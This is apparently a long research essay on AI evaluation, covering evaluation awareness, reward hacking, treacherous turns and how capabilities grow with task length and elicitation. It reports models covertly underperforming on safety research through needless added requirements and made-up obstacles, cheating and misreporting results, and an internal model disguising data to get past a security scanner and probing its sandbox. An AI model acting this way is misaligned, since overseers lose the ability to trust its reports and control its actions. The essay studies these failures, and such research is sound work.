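In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic wrote two sets of synthetic documents, one describing a Claude that often exploits flaws in its reward and one describing a Claude that never does. Neither set contained demonstrations of the behaviour. The largest model originally exploited flaws in 4.7% of its responses to tasks meant to elicit this. The rate was 9.1% after training on the first set and 3.5% after training on the second. A separate model, Haiku, showed the same pattern (4.1%, 7.2% and 2.9%). In two other models, one of the sets did not have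 the expected effect.

More serious cheating remained rare. When a flaw in the grading code allowed a model to overwrite its own test, the Haiku model trained on the pro-hacking documents tried to do so in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% without them. Realistic further training removed this increase and nearly all of the increase in deception, though traces of milder effects remained. But the documents could still affect behaviour later. In another experiment, the researchers used ordinary training to reduce reward-seeking to a very low level, then put the models in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. Reward-seeking rose much more in the models that had trained on the pro-hacking documents.

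Hu and colleagues used a large amount of text on this single theme, about 150 million tokens, so their results show that the effect exists but not how strong it is in ordinary training.

Text about AI may also influence what a model infers from its own behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* found that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks became misaligned more generally. Its explanation is that the model had learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with bad AI, so learning to cheat made it more likely to act like a bad AI in other ways. When the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that cheating was acceptable, misalignment fell by 75% to 90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time.

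*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether developers could break this apparent association with training text. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws. The model still became misaligned after learning to cheat. Tice and colleagues also failed to prevent this kind of spread with their good examples. Documents seem to change a model's default answers much more easily than they protect it from what it later learns through reinforcement learning.

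*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a forum post about the Anthropic work, argues that publishing descriptions of how AI could go wrong may make later AI more likely to behave that way. The experiments give this only modest support. Adding examples of AI behaving well improved models' behavior far more than removing discussion of AI did, and withholding such descriptions would hinder research. The case for withholding technical details is stronger. Tice and colleagues note that detailed discussions of how developers monitor models' reasoning could help a model infer when it is being monitored, and they would consider filtering those discussions out.

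### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to read a model's written reasoning and count how often it mentions that it might be in a test. Researchers call such mentions verbalized awareness. The method misses any model that recognises a test but writes nothing about it.

Researchers can also look inside the model with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell test prompts from prompts from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models, and in each one the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the classifier rates a random test prompt as more likely to be a test than a random real prompt, so 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. All six models therefore held some information about the difference. However,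 a probe may pick up on differences in wording that don't affect how the model acts.

jeibros, in *Claude knows when you're testing it*, describes similar work at Anthropic. Researchers found signs of unspoken awareness in 16% to 26% of transcripts from safety evaluations and in under 1% of real conversations. The signs became weaker when they rewrote the test prompts to sound more like real users.

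Researchers have to vary a model's awareness of being tested to learn whether it affects behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, did this in a 2025 study of covert actions, such as lying and secretly breaking rules. Special training had cut the rate of covert actions in OpenAI's model o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reported that covert actions rose when the researchers removed signs of test awareness from the models' reasoning and fell when they added such signs. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have been limited to tests.

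Anthropic has suppressed internal patterns associated with awareness of being tested while its models run. In Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing one such pattern moderately increased misaligned behaviour, and suppressing others had much less effect, according to the system card passage in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of this awareness in about 29% of test transcripts. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of that model's system card, reports that suppressing the awareness made the model cooperate more with misuse but changed deception and power-seeking little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 did without suppression. On these figures, awareness of being tested made the models look somewhat better behaved than they were.

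### Whether awareness grows from one generation to the next

Models have shown signs of awareness that they are being tested since at least 2024, when Claude 3 Opus remarked during a retrieval task that it might be in a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes this case and a later one, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 could often identify the exact purpose of an alignment test. Also in 2025, Needham and colleagues systematically studied how models tell evaluations from deployment.

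Larger models seem to be more aware of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that this awareness rose with the number of parameters according to a power law, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor multiplies measured awareness by a constant factor. The fit is a useful guide to the trend, but it is based on only a few model families.

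In October 2025, Anthropic declined to publish Claude Haiku 4.5's full results on a set of extreme scenarios, including blackmail, because the model so often said it was being tested, according to the system card quoted by Willison (2025). In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 said this significantly more often than earlier models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI had found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no test awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

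However, Apollo found verbalized awareness of alignment tests in 43% of samples from a version of GPT-5.5 but only 16% from the later GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Forkast. Sol may have recognized fewer tests, or it may have recognized just as many and written about them less, and verbalized awareness alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

OpenAI said in December 2026 that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests than the last. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reported that stronger models notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a certain behaviour. A test that looked realistic to one generation can look artificial to the next, even if the developer built it from real conversations.

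Two causes probably contribute to the growth in test recognition. More capable models are better at noticing when something is unusual, and newer models have trained on more text about tests. Comparisons between generations don't separate these causes, so it is hard to say how much of the growth comes from deployment. Recognition is also far from perfect. In 2026, Claude models attacked real systems during tests that, according to Anthropic, they had been told were simulations.

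### Sandbagging

A model with evaluation awareness could sandbag selectively, doing badly on tests it recognises as measuring dangerous capabilities and performing normally elsewhere. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes two kinds of motive from Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report. A model might hold back because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or for a misaligned reason, such as improving its chances of deployment or reducing the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to underperform.

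In the best-documented recent case of covert underperformance, OpenAI's researchers noticed while using GPT-6 Astra that it was adding unnecessary requirements to safety research tasks, abandoning working solutions, and reporting obstacles that it had caused or that didn't exist. Its written reasoning usually showed no decision to do poorly, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to flag the behaviour. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's report at length.

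OpenAI then built matched coding tasks and presented them as either safety research or capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research and about 16% when they were presented as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. In staff's daily use, Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so in 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests. These figures may be too low, because much of the underperformance in the experiment occurred without any such decision appearing in Astra's reasoning.

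The gap looks more like reluctance than a plan to sabotage safety research. It shrank substantially only when OpenAI excluded every attempt in which Astra had expressed even brief ethical doubt, and instructions to be careful made it 50% larger. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that the model finds such tasks "sketchy" and doesn't want to refuse openly, which is plausible because safety research often involves building attacks or training models to misbehave. But as the researcher Neel Nanda objected, an aligned model would tell the user that it didn't want to help. The motive also makes little difference to the score when someone is trying to measure what a model can do.

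### The treacherous turn

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more general worry about testing an AI before giving it more freedom. He considered watching a superintelligent AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. He objected that a sufficiently intelligent unfriendly AI would also behave well there, because that would get it released. It would show its real aims only once people could no longer stop it. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) reproduces the passage.

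Arbital's *Context disaster* illustrates how an AI might gradually learn to hold back actions its programmers would prevent. Programmers build an AI to make people smile. While it is weak, it can do this only by being useful. Later it discovers tickling, and the programmers change its goals to rule that out. Later still, it realises that giving people heroin would produce a great deal of what it counts as happiness. Because it remembers the earlier correction, it predicts that the programmers would change its goals again, so it waits to use heroin until they can't interfere. A real model could get similar knowledge from training text about how developers corrected its predecessors.

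Arbital also gives a semi-formal definition. Let V be the value of an outcome to people, with 0 for never running the AI at all. Let π₁ be the plan that best serves the AI's own goals among its present options, and π₂ the best plan among the wider options it will have later. E stands for the value that somebody expects. A treacherous turn then meets three conditions:

- People expect the present plan to turn out well: E(people, now)[V | π₁] > 0
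- The AI expects it to turn out badly for people: E(AI, now)[V | π₁] < 0
- The AI later expects its new plan to turn out badly for people: E(AI, later)[V | π₂] < 0

If the second condition is reversed, the AI also expects the present plan to turn out well, and there is no deception. Things go wrong later only because the AI has more actions to choose from, including some that serve its goals and harm people. Arbital calls this "more options, more problems". In both cases, people who look only at behaviour see the same good record early on.

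Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, built a toy model of the treacherous turn in a 2016 blog post, using characters from a Zelda video game. An agent, L, wants hearts. A shopkeeper, S, has a machine that makes them and rewards L for delivering crystals. L could get more hearts by seizing the machine, so S surrounds it with ice and keeps a button that kills L. The map also contains a bow that can break ice and kill S. S can't forbid the bow, because L needs it to reach crystals behind other blocks of ice.

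Armstrong then supposed that L changes by random mutation and that versions that please S get copied more. Being a little rude to other characters helps L collect crystals, but S removes any version that it sees being rude. The most successful versions are therefore rude in ways that S can't detect. Over time, selection favours better and better concealment, which could eventually hide something much worse than rudeness. A version that became dangerous before it could hide this would not survive. The model depends on strong assumptions, notably that S's inspections always have gaps.

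Michaël Trazzi has since programmed a version of the scenario on a grid of 6 by 4 squares, with episodes of 200 steps. For the first 100 steps, an arrow had only a 50% chance of killing the shopkeeper, and a miss brought a heavy penalty. After that, arrows never missed. A simple learning program collected crystals for 100 steps and then killed the shopkeeper. But Ashcraft, Karra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the program had only memorised a sequence of moves, and that it failed if it started from a different square.

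Ashcraft and colleagues could not get the same behaviour to arise naturally in neural networks. Once a network had learned to collect crystals, it stopped exploring and never discovered that turning against the shopkeeper earned more reward. They could deliberately train the behaviour by rewarding treachery whenever the agent held the better bow. Two agents trained this way behaved as intended in 75% and 88% of episodes in which they received the bow partway through. So a network can represent a treacherous turn, but these experiments give no evidence that one would develop on its own.

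One case, from around 2001, arose unprompted and involved no intelligence. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and mutate. To stop them from evolving to replicate faster, his system measured each mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then began to rise.

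Ofria discovered that the test environment always used the same inputs. The organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly outside it. He changed the inputs to match the normal environment, which helped, but some organisms then only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent in the normal environment and eliminating any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

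Muehlhauser presents the story as a treacherous turn that has already happened. Unlike Bostrom's version, it involved no planning, since the organisms knew nothing about Ofria. That arguably makes it more relevant to incremental deployment, because it shows that a fixed test can select for whatever passes it. Something similar could happen if a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes the same test, even if no version of the model intends it. The remedy that worked for Ofria was more like monitoring a model in use than improving the test before release.

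### Mixed signs in current models

An AI preparing a treacherous turn should behave best when it thinks it is being tested, but current models often don't. In November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool Codex. Infobae reported that the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Yet all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

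The models' beliefs about the test's purpose seem to explain much of this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in the material. In the second case, they perhaps treated real warnings as part of an attack. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result suggests that evaluation awareness can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

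Anthropic saw a related pattern in Hacker Opus, an experimental model that it trained on deliberately faulty tasks, where cheating was often the way to succeed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* reports that the model cheated freely on graded tasks but behaved no worse than the regular model elsewhere. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot, but Anthropic could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Its misbehaviour depended on the situation, as in a treacherous turn, but it behaved worst when it expected to be checked.

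Models still often write down that they suspect a test, and probes can detect some of the suspicion they don't write down. Suppressing awareness of being tested has so far revealed moderate changes rather than a hidden personality. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, argue that current models offer a chance to study this kind of reasoning directly, before it matters more. That chance may not last, because little of Astra's underperformance was visible in its reasoning.

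A small experiment from November 2026 is less reassuring. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. Claude Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The author did the work in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and later withdrew a more alarming title.

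Fable 5.2 also had a cheating rate near zero in most of the author's other test environments. The automatic grader flagged a few cases, which at first looked like grading errors, but a closer reading showed that the model had cheated and then misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had a weakness.

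## How larger tasks turn small improvements into new abilities

An agent that works for hours takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and a mistake at any one of them can spoil the whole job. A slight gain in reliability that hardly matters on short jobs can therefore determine whether the agent ever finishes a long one. This is one way steady progress from model to model can look to users like a sudden new ability.

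### Small errors over many steps

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and a single error ruins the task, then its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

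If an agent's success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, its score on a test of 10-step tasks rises from 90% to 99%, which looks like a minor refinement. On a 1,000-step task, the same improvement takes the agent from one success in about 23,000 attempts to better than one in three, so in practice it gains the ability to do a task it couldn't do before.

The formula also gives the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time: n = ln 0.5 / ln p, or roughly 0.69 / (1 − p). This is 69 steps if the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and 693 at 99.9%. Halving the error rate doubles this length, so if each new model cuts the error rate by the same proportion, the length grows exponentially from model to model.

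The formula's most important omission is that agents can recover from mistakes. They run their code, read the error message and try again. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes, its effective error rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). An agent that errs on 1% of steps and repairs nine errors in ten does as well as one that errs on 0.1% of steps and repairs none. Better checking could therefore let an agent complete tasks ten times longer, even if it makes mistakes as often as before.

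*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also notes that asking a model to reconsider can lead it to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. It describes experiments in which earlier errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without reasoning first. When Qwen3 reasoned first, its accuracy stayed relatively stable over 100 turns.

Steps also differ in difficulty, and some are beyond a given model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures were random slips at a uniform rate, nearly all of these tasks would have shown mixed results. Some of the consistent failures may come from a single missing fact, as the previous section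 described.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported that large language models had abilities that smaller ones lacked and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On some arithmetic tasks, for example, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then climbed steeply.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. A common scoring method counted an answer as right only if every symbol was correct. On five-digit answers, a model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%, and one that gets each right 90% of the time scores 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, abrupt jumps turned into steady improvement. Their explanation is essentially the pⁿ formula, with n as the length of the answer.

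Both groups were partly right. Partial credit better describes how the model is changing, but the strict score is often closer to what someone can do with it. For example, an intruder who gets through nine of a network's ten defences has not reached the data. A model can improve smoothly on one measure and still gain a practical ability suddenly, so Schaeffer's result doesn't make the ability any less sudden for the people it affects.

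A developer who knows an agent's error rate per step, and how fast it is falling, could in principle work out when the agent will be able to complete a 1,000-step task, and so have some warning of a dangerous ability. In practice, the developer also needs to know how many steps the dangerous task takes and how many of its own errors the agent will fix, and will rarely know either very well.

Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has a scale on which each extra unit always means the same improvement. Scores can usually rank models, but a small rise in a score can mean an enormous gain in capability or almost none. He points out that for some achievements, such as scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero would be transformative.

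If a hacker can make many independent attempts, and failures have few consequences, a 5% chance of success per attempt becomes a 90% chance of at least one success after 45 attempts. Few people would rely on a coding tool that failed 19 times out of 20. An ability can therefore become dangerous at a success rate far below what ordinary work requires, and users may still be complaining that the model is unreliable when this happens.

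### How long the tasks have become

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of task length. METR has skilled people complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

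Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. They attributed the growth mainly to improvements in reliability, adapting to mistakes, logical reasoning and tool use. The first two are what we would expect from the pⁿ formula and its extension for recovery.

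*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 could do tasks of about 30 seconds and GPT-4 tasks of about 4 minutes. GPT-5 reached roughly 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The estimate for Opus had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

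METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often makes time horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, since only about 230 tasks cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks were almost as hard for the systems as 30-minute tasks. Difficulty rose more steadily at other lengths. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement could take a model most of the way from 3 minutes to 30 at once.

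The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and a poor guide to reliable performance. The 80% horizon is indeed much shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was about 20 minutes, compared with about 55 minutes for the 50% horizon. With a constant error rate, the pⁿ formula predicts a ratio of 3.1 between the two, which is close to the observed ratio. Marcus's objection is a good one for anyone deciding whether to hand a job to an AI system, but it is less reassuring about misuse, where succeeding in half of all attempts may be enough.

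*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse where success depended on judgement. METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful. However, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were borderline by METR's standard, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

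Agents' results on real work are also more modest than benchmarks suggest. In OpenAI's internal measurements, agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. Success varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, about 33 to 41 times shorter than extrapolations from benchmarks imply. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project. Naam accepts that someone who knows the work might be up to ten times faster, which would still leave a gap of three or four times.

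OpenAI's figures also allow a rough check of the pⁿ formula. Under the formula, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours should fall to about 21% on tasks of four to eight hours. The actual rate was 35%. Recovery from errors and the mix of easy and hard tasks probably each explain some of the difference. Across a whole workload, abilities seem to arrive more gradually than the formula implies, even if the change on a particular task is abrupt.

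The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. A project that falls slightly short counts as a failure. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Under the pⁿ formula, an agent could go from 2.5% to 40% if its error rate per step fell only about fourfold, whether a project takes a hundred steps or a thousand.

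An agent that scores high on freelance projects may still be unable to replace an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. But the models lag mostly in skills whose results are hard to check. Breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, so METR's well-defined software tasks may be a better guide to hacking than to office work.

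### How much users hand over

Task size also depends on how much people let an agent do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Anthropic's models, including the coding agent Claude Code. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

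In its longest sessions, Claude Code worked for longer and longer before stopping, and this growth did not jump when Anthropic released a new model. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* concludes that users give models less freedom than the models could handle, which it calls a deployment overhang. A model's effective abilities can therefore grow for months after its last evaluation because people start giving it bigger jobs.

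Claude Code normally asks the user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 or more sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to have switched from checking every action in advance to watching for trouble. Some of the difference may be unrelated to trust, since people who like working this way may also use the tool more.

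Monitoring works best when users can tell that something is going wrong. This gets harder as tasks get longer, because a run of several hours can contain thousands of actions that nobody reads.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI ran into this problem in 2026 with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. After running its usual evaluations, OpenAI gave some of its staff limited, monitored access to the model, and it did things that the evaluations had not captured.

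The new model differed from earlier models mainly in its persistence. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, while the new model often kept trying and sometimes looked for a way around it. The GitHub submission described in the previous section was one result. Earlier models had also tried to submit their work, but they stopped before finding a weakness in the sandbox.

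In another case, the model found that other systems had solved its problem and that their solutions were private. It tried to retrieve them from the system that ran the evaluation. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending so that the scanner would not recognise it. It stated this purpose in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a safeguard that judged one action at a time could miss their combined effect.

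Shorter evaluations would miss such behaviour partly because small risks add up over many steps. If an agent has a chance q of doing something unwanted at each step, the chance that it does so at least once in n steps is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.1%, the chance is 1% in a run of 10 steps and 63% in a run of 1,000. An agent is therefore more likely to do something unwanted on a longer task, even though it is less likely to complete the whole task. The chance per step probably isn't constant. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long runs, so an agent may be most likely to break a rule late in a job, which a short test never reaches.

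OpenAI paused internal use, built new evaluations from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions for longer. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor that follows each whole session and can pause it and alert the user.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines on the company's network without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and, by July 20, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

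OpenAI regards the episode as a success for iterative deployment. It was one in an important respect, because limited use revealed a gap in the evaluations before outside customers had the model, and the company used what it learned. But the limits on access did not contain everything the model did, because it had already published its work on the open internet. The replay was also a fairly easy test, since OpenAI designed the safeguards after studying these failures. A few weeks without a serious incident is useful evidence about the jobs staff gave the model in that time, but weaker evidence about longer jobs they might give it next.

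### Whether bounded tasks stay bounded

A different way of automating work might avoid long, independent runs. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that advanced AI need not be one general agent pursuing its own goals. He described a growing collection of services, each performing a limited task, such as translating a text or proposing a design. Developing new services would itself be a service, so the collection could eventually do almost anything people wanted, including improving AI. It could include agents, but progress would not depend on them.

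This picture is attractive for safety because people can restrict the information and resources each service receives, and use competing services to check one another's work. Drexler also thought that practical tasks favour breaking work into smaller parts, and that competition gives people little reason to hand strategic decisions to AI.

Some large tasks can be divided into small parts that are done separately. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because nobody has to keep track of the whole. Such work can grow enormously without any part getting longer. Debugging a complicated system is harder to divide, since each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. Breaking into a well-defended network is probably more like debugging, and so is much of AI research.

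When a task can be divided, people can also combine models that each do one part of it. *Gradual takeoff, fast failure*, an essay written when GPT-4 was new, describes a hypothetical system built from separate models that predict events, judge outcomes and plan actions. Each model is well understood and no better than a person at its own job. A programmer connects them with a simple search procedure and gives the system tools, and the combination can do things that no person could. The essay is speculative, and its prediction that the connecting software would be nearly trivial may be too strong. But it gives a convincing account of owners' incentive to give a useful system more tools and let it run for longer.

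The pⁿ formula gives another reason why the boundaries between services may disappear. In a chain of services that take ten steps each, a person might check the work after each service. At 99% reliability per step, the person finds a fault in about one service out of ten, which makes checking worthwhile. At 99.9%, it is about one in a hundred, and at 99.99%, one in a thousand. The checks then look like a waste of time, and somebody removes them. The chain now runs from start to finish without human review, even though each service still does the same task as before.

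Drexler warned that AI services could empower bad actors and help people build dangerous agents, and he left the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" to further study. OpenAI's experience suggests that one such condition is that somebody must set and enforce limits on the whole chain of actions. Its model reached a result that nobody would have approved through a series of small actions that were each acceptable, and limits on the individual actions did not prevent it.

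## Capabilities discovered only after release

A model can become more capable after release even if its developer never changes it again. Users give it longer tasks, find better ways to prompt it, connect it to new software, or pay for it to spend more time on each question. Much of this elicitation happens after the developer has finished testing.

### How a finished model improves

The table lists five ways to get more capability from a finished model. The entries in the last column are for a model that the developer runs on its own servers.

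| Method | Who can use it | What the developer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Any user | The prompts, but often not whether they worked |
| Tools and scaffolds | Anyone who can program or copy a program | Calls to the model, but not what the software does between them |
| Further training | Customers whom the developer allows to fine-tune | The training data and the resulting model |
| More computing time per question | Anyone who can pay | The amount of use, unless someone spreads it over many accounts |
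| Combination with other models | Anyone with access to both | Only its own model's share of the work |

Further training changes the weights, but only in a copy of the original model. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use all five methods without the developer seeing it.

### Step-by-step prompting

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. About 20 months later, in January 2022, Jason Wei and other researchers at Google published a method called chain-of-thought prompting. People already included a few example questions and answers in their prompts. Wei's group added the reasoning steps to each example, and the model then wrote out its own steps before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, this raised the score of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion parameters from 15.6% to 46.9%.

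OpenAI had given that version extra training in following instructions, so the result doesn't show exactly what the 2020 model could have scored. But both scores came from the same weights, and the only difference was a few lines of text that any customer could have written.

Testing step-by-step prompting on a weaker model first would not have given much warning of its effect on stronger ones. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) observe that step-by-step prompting usually helps larger models more, and that many such techniques only start to work once a model is big enough. Someone who tested one on a small model and saw no benefit could reasonably have given up on it.

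### Measuring the gain in training compute

It is hard to compare a prompt that helps with arithmetic and a tool that helps with factual questions. Davidson and colleagues convert both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, where "compute" means the amount of computation spent on training:

1. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C, and measure its performance, p.
2. Add the technique and measure the performance again. Call the new result p*.
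3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. The compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

Step-by-step prompting raised the GSM8K score of Google's 62-billion-parameter PaLM model by more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter version did. Google trained both models on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times the compute (540/62). The improvement from prompting was therefore equivalent to increasing training compute about ninefold.

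| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | About 9 on word problems | None | Up to 10 times |
| Training a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts and arithmetic, none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Writing 100 solutions and letting a trained verifier choose | Over 26 on word problems | 0.05% | 200 times |
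| An agent that tests and revises its own code | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Training a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original. They estimate that the compute for training GPT-4 cost around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000. Some techniques needed less than 0.01%, or $5,000. Far more organisations can therefore afford to improve a frontier model than the very few that can train one.

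The individual figures are unreliable. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on papers whose authors had reasons to choose tests that favored their techniques. Step-by-step prompting also looks better than it was because Google had trained the largest PaLM on too little text for its size, and newer models showed smaller gains. A figure can also be high because extra training hardly helps with the task. When Davidson and colleagues tried to calculate an exact gain for one combination of techniques on hard mathematics, they got 1,200,000, and they regard some of these estimates as implausibly high.

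The measure also fails for some of the most worrying cases. In 2023 Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to web search and laboratory robots, and the agent planned and carried out the synthesis of several chemicals. No amount of training would let a model do this without equipment, so there is no equivalent amount of training, C′, to estimate.

### The same model on two setups

Newer models still depend heavily on the software around them. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways to run a model on the benchmark. In the Standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

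| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
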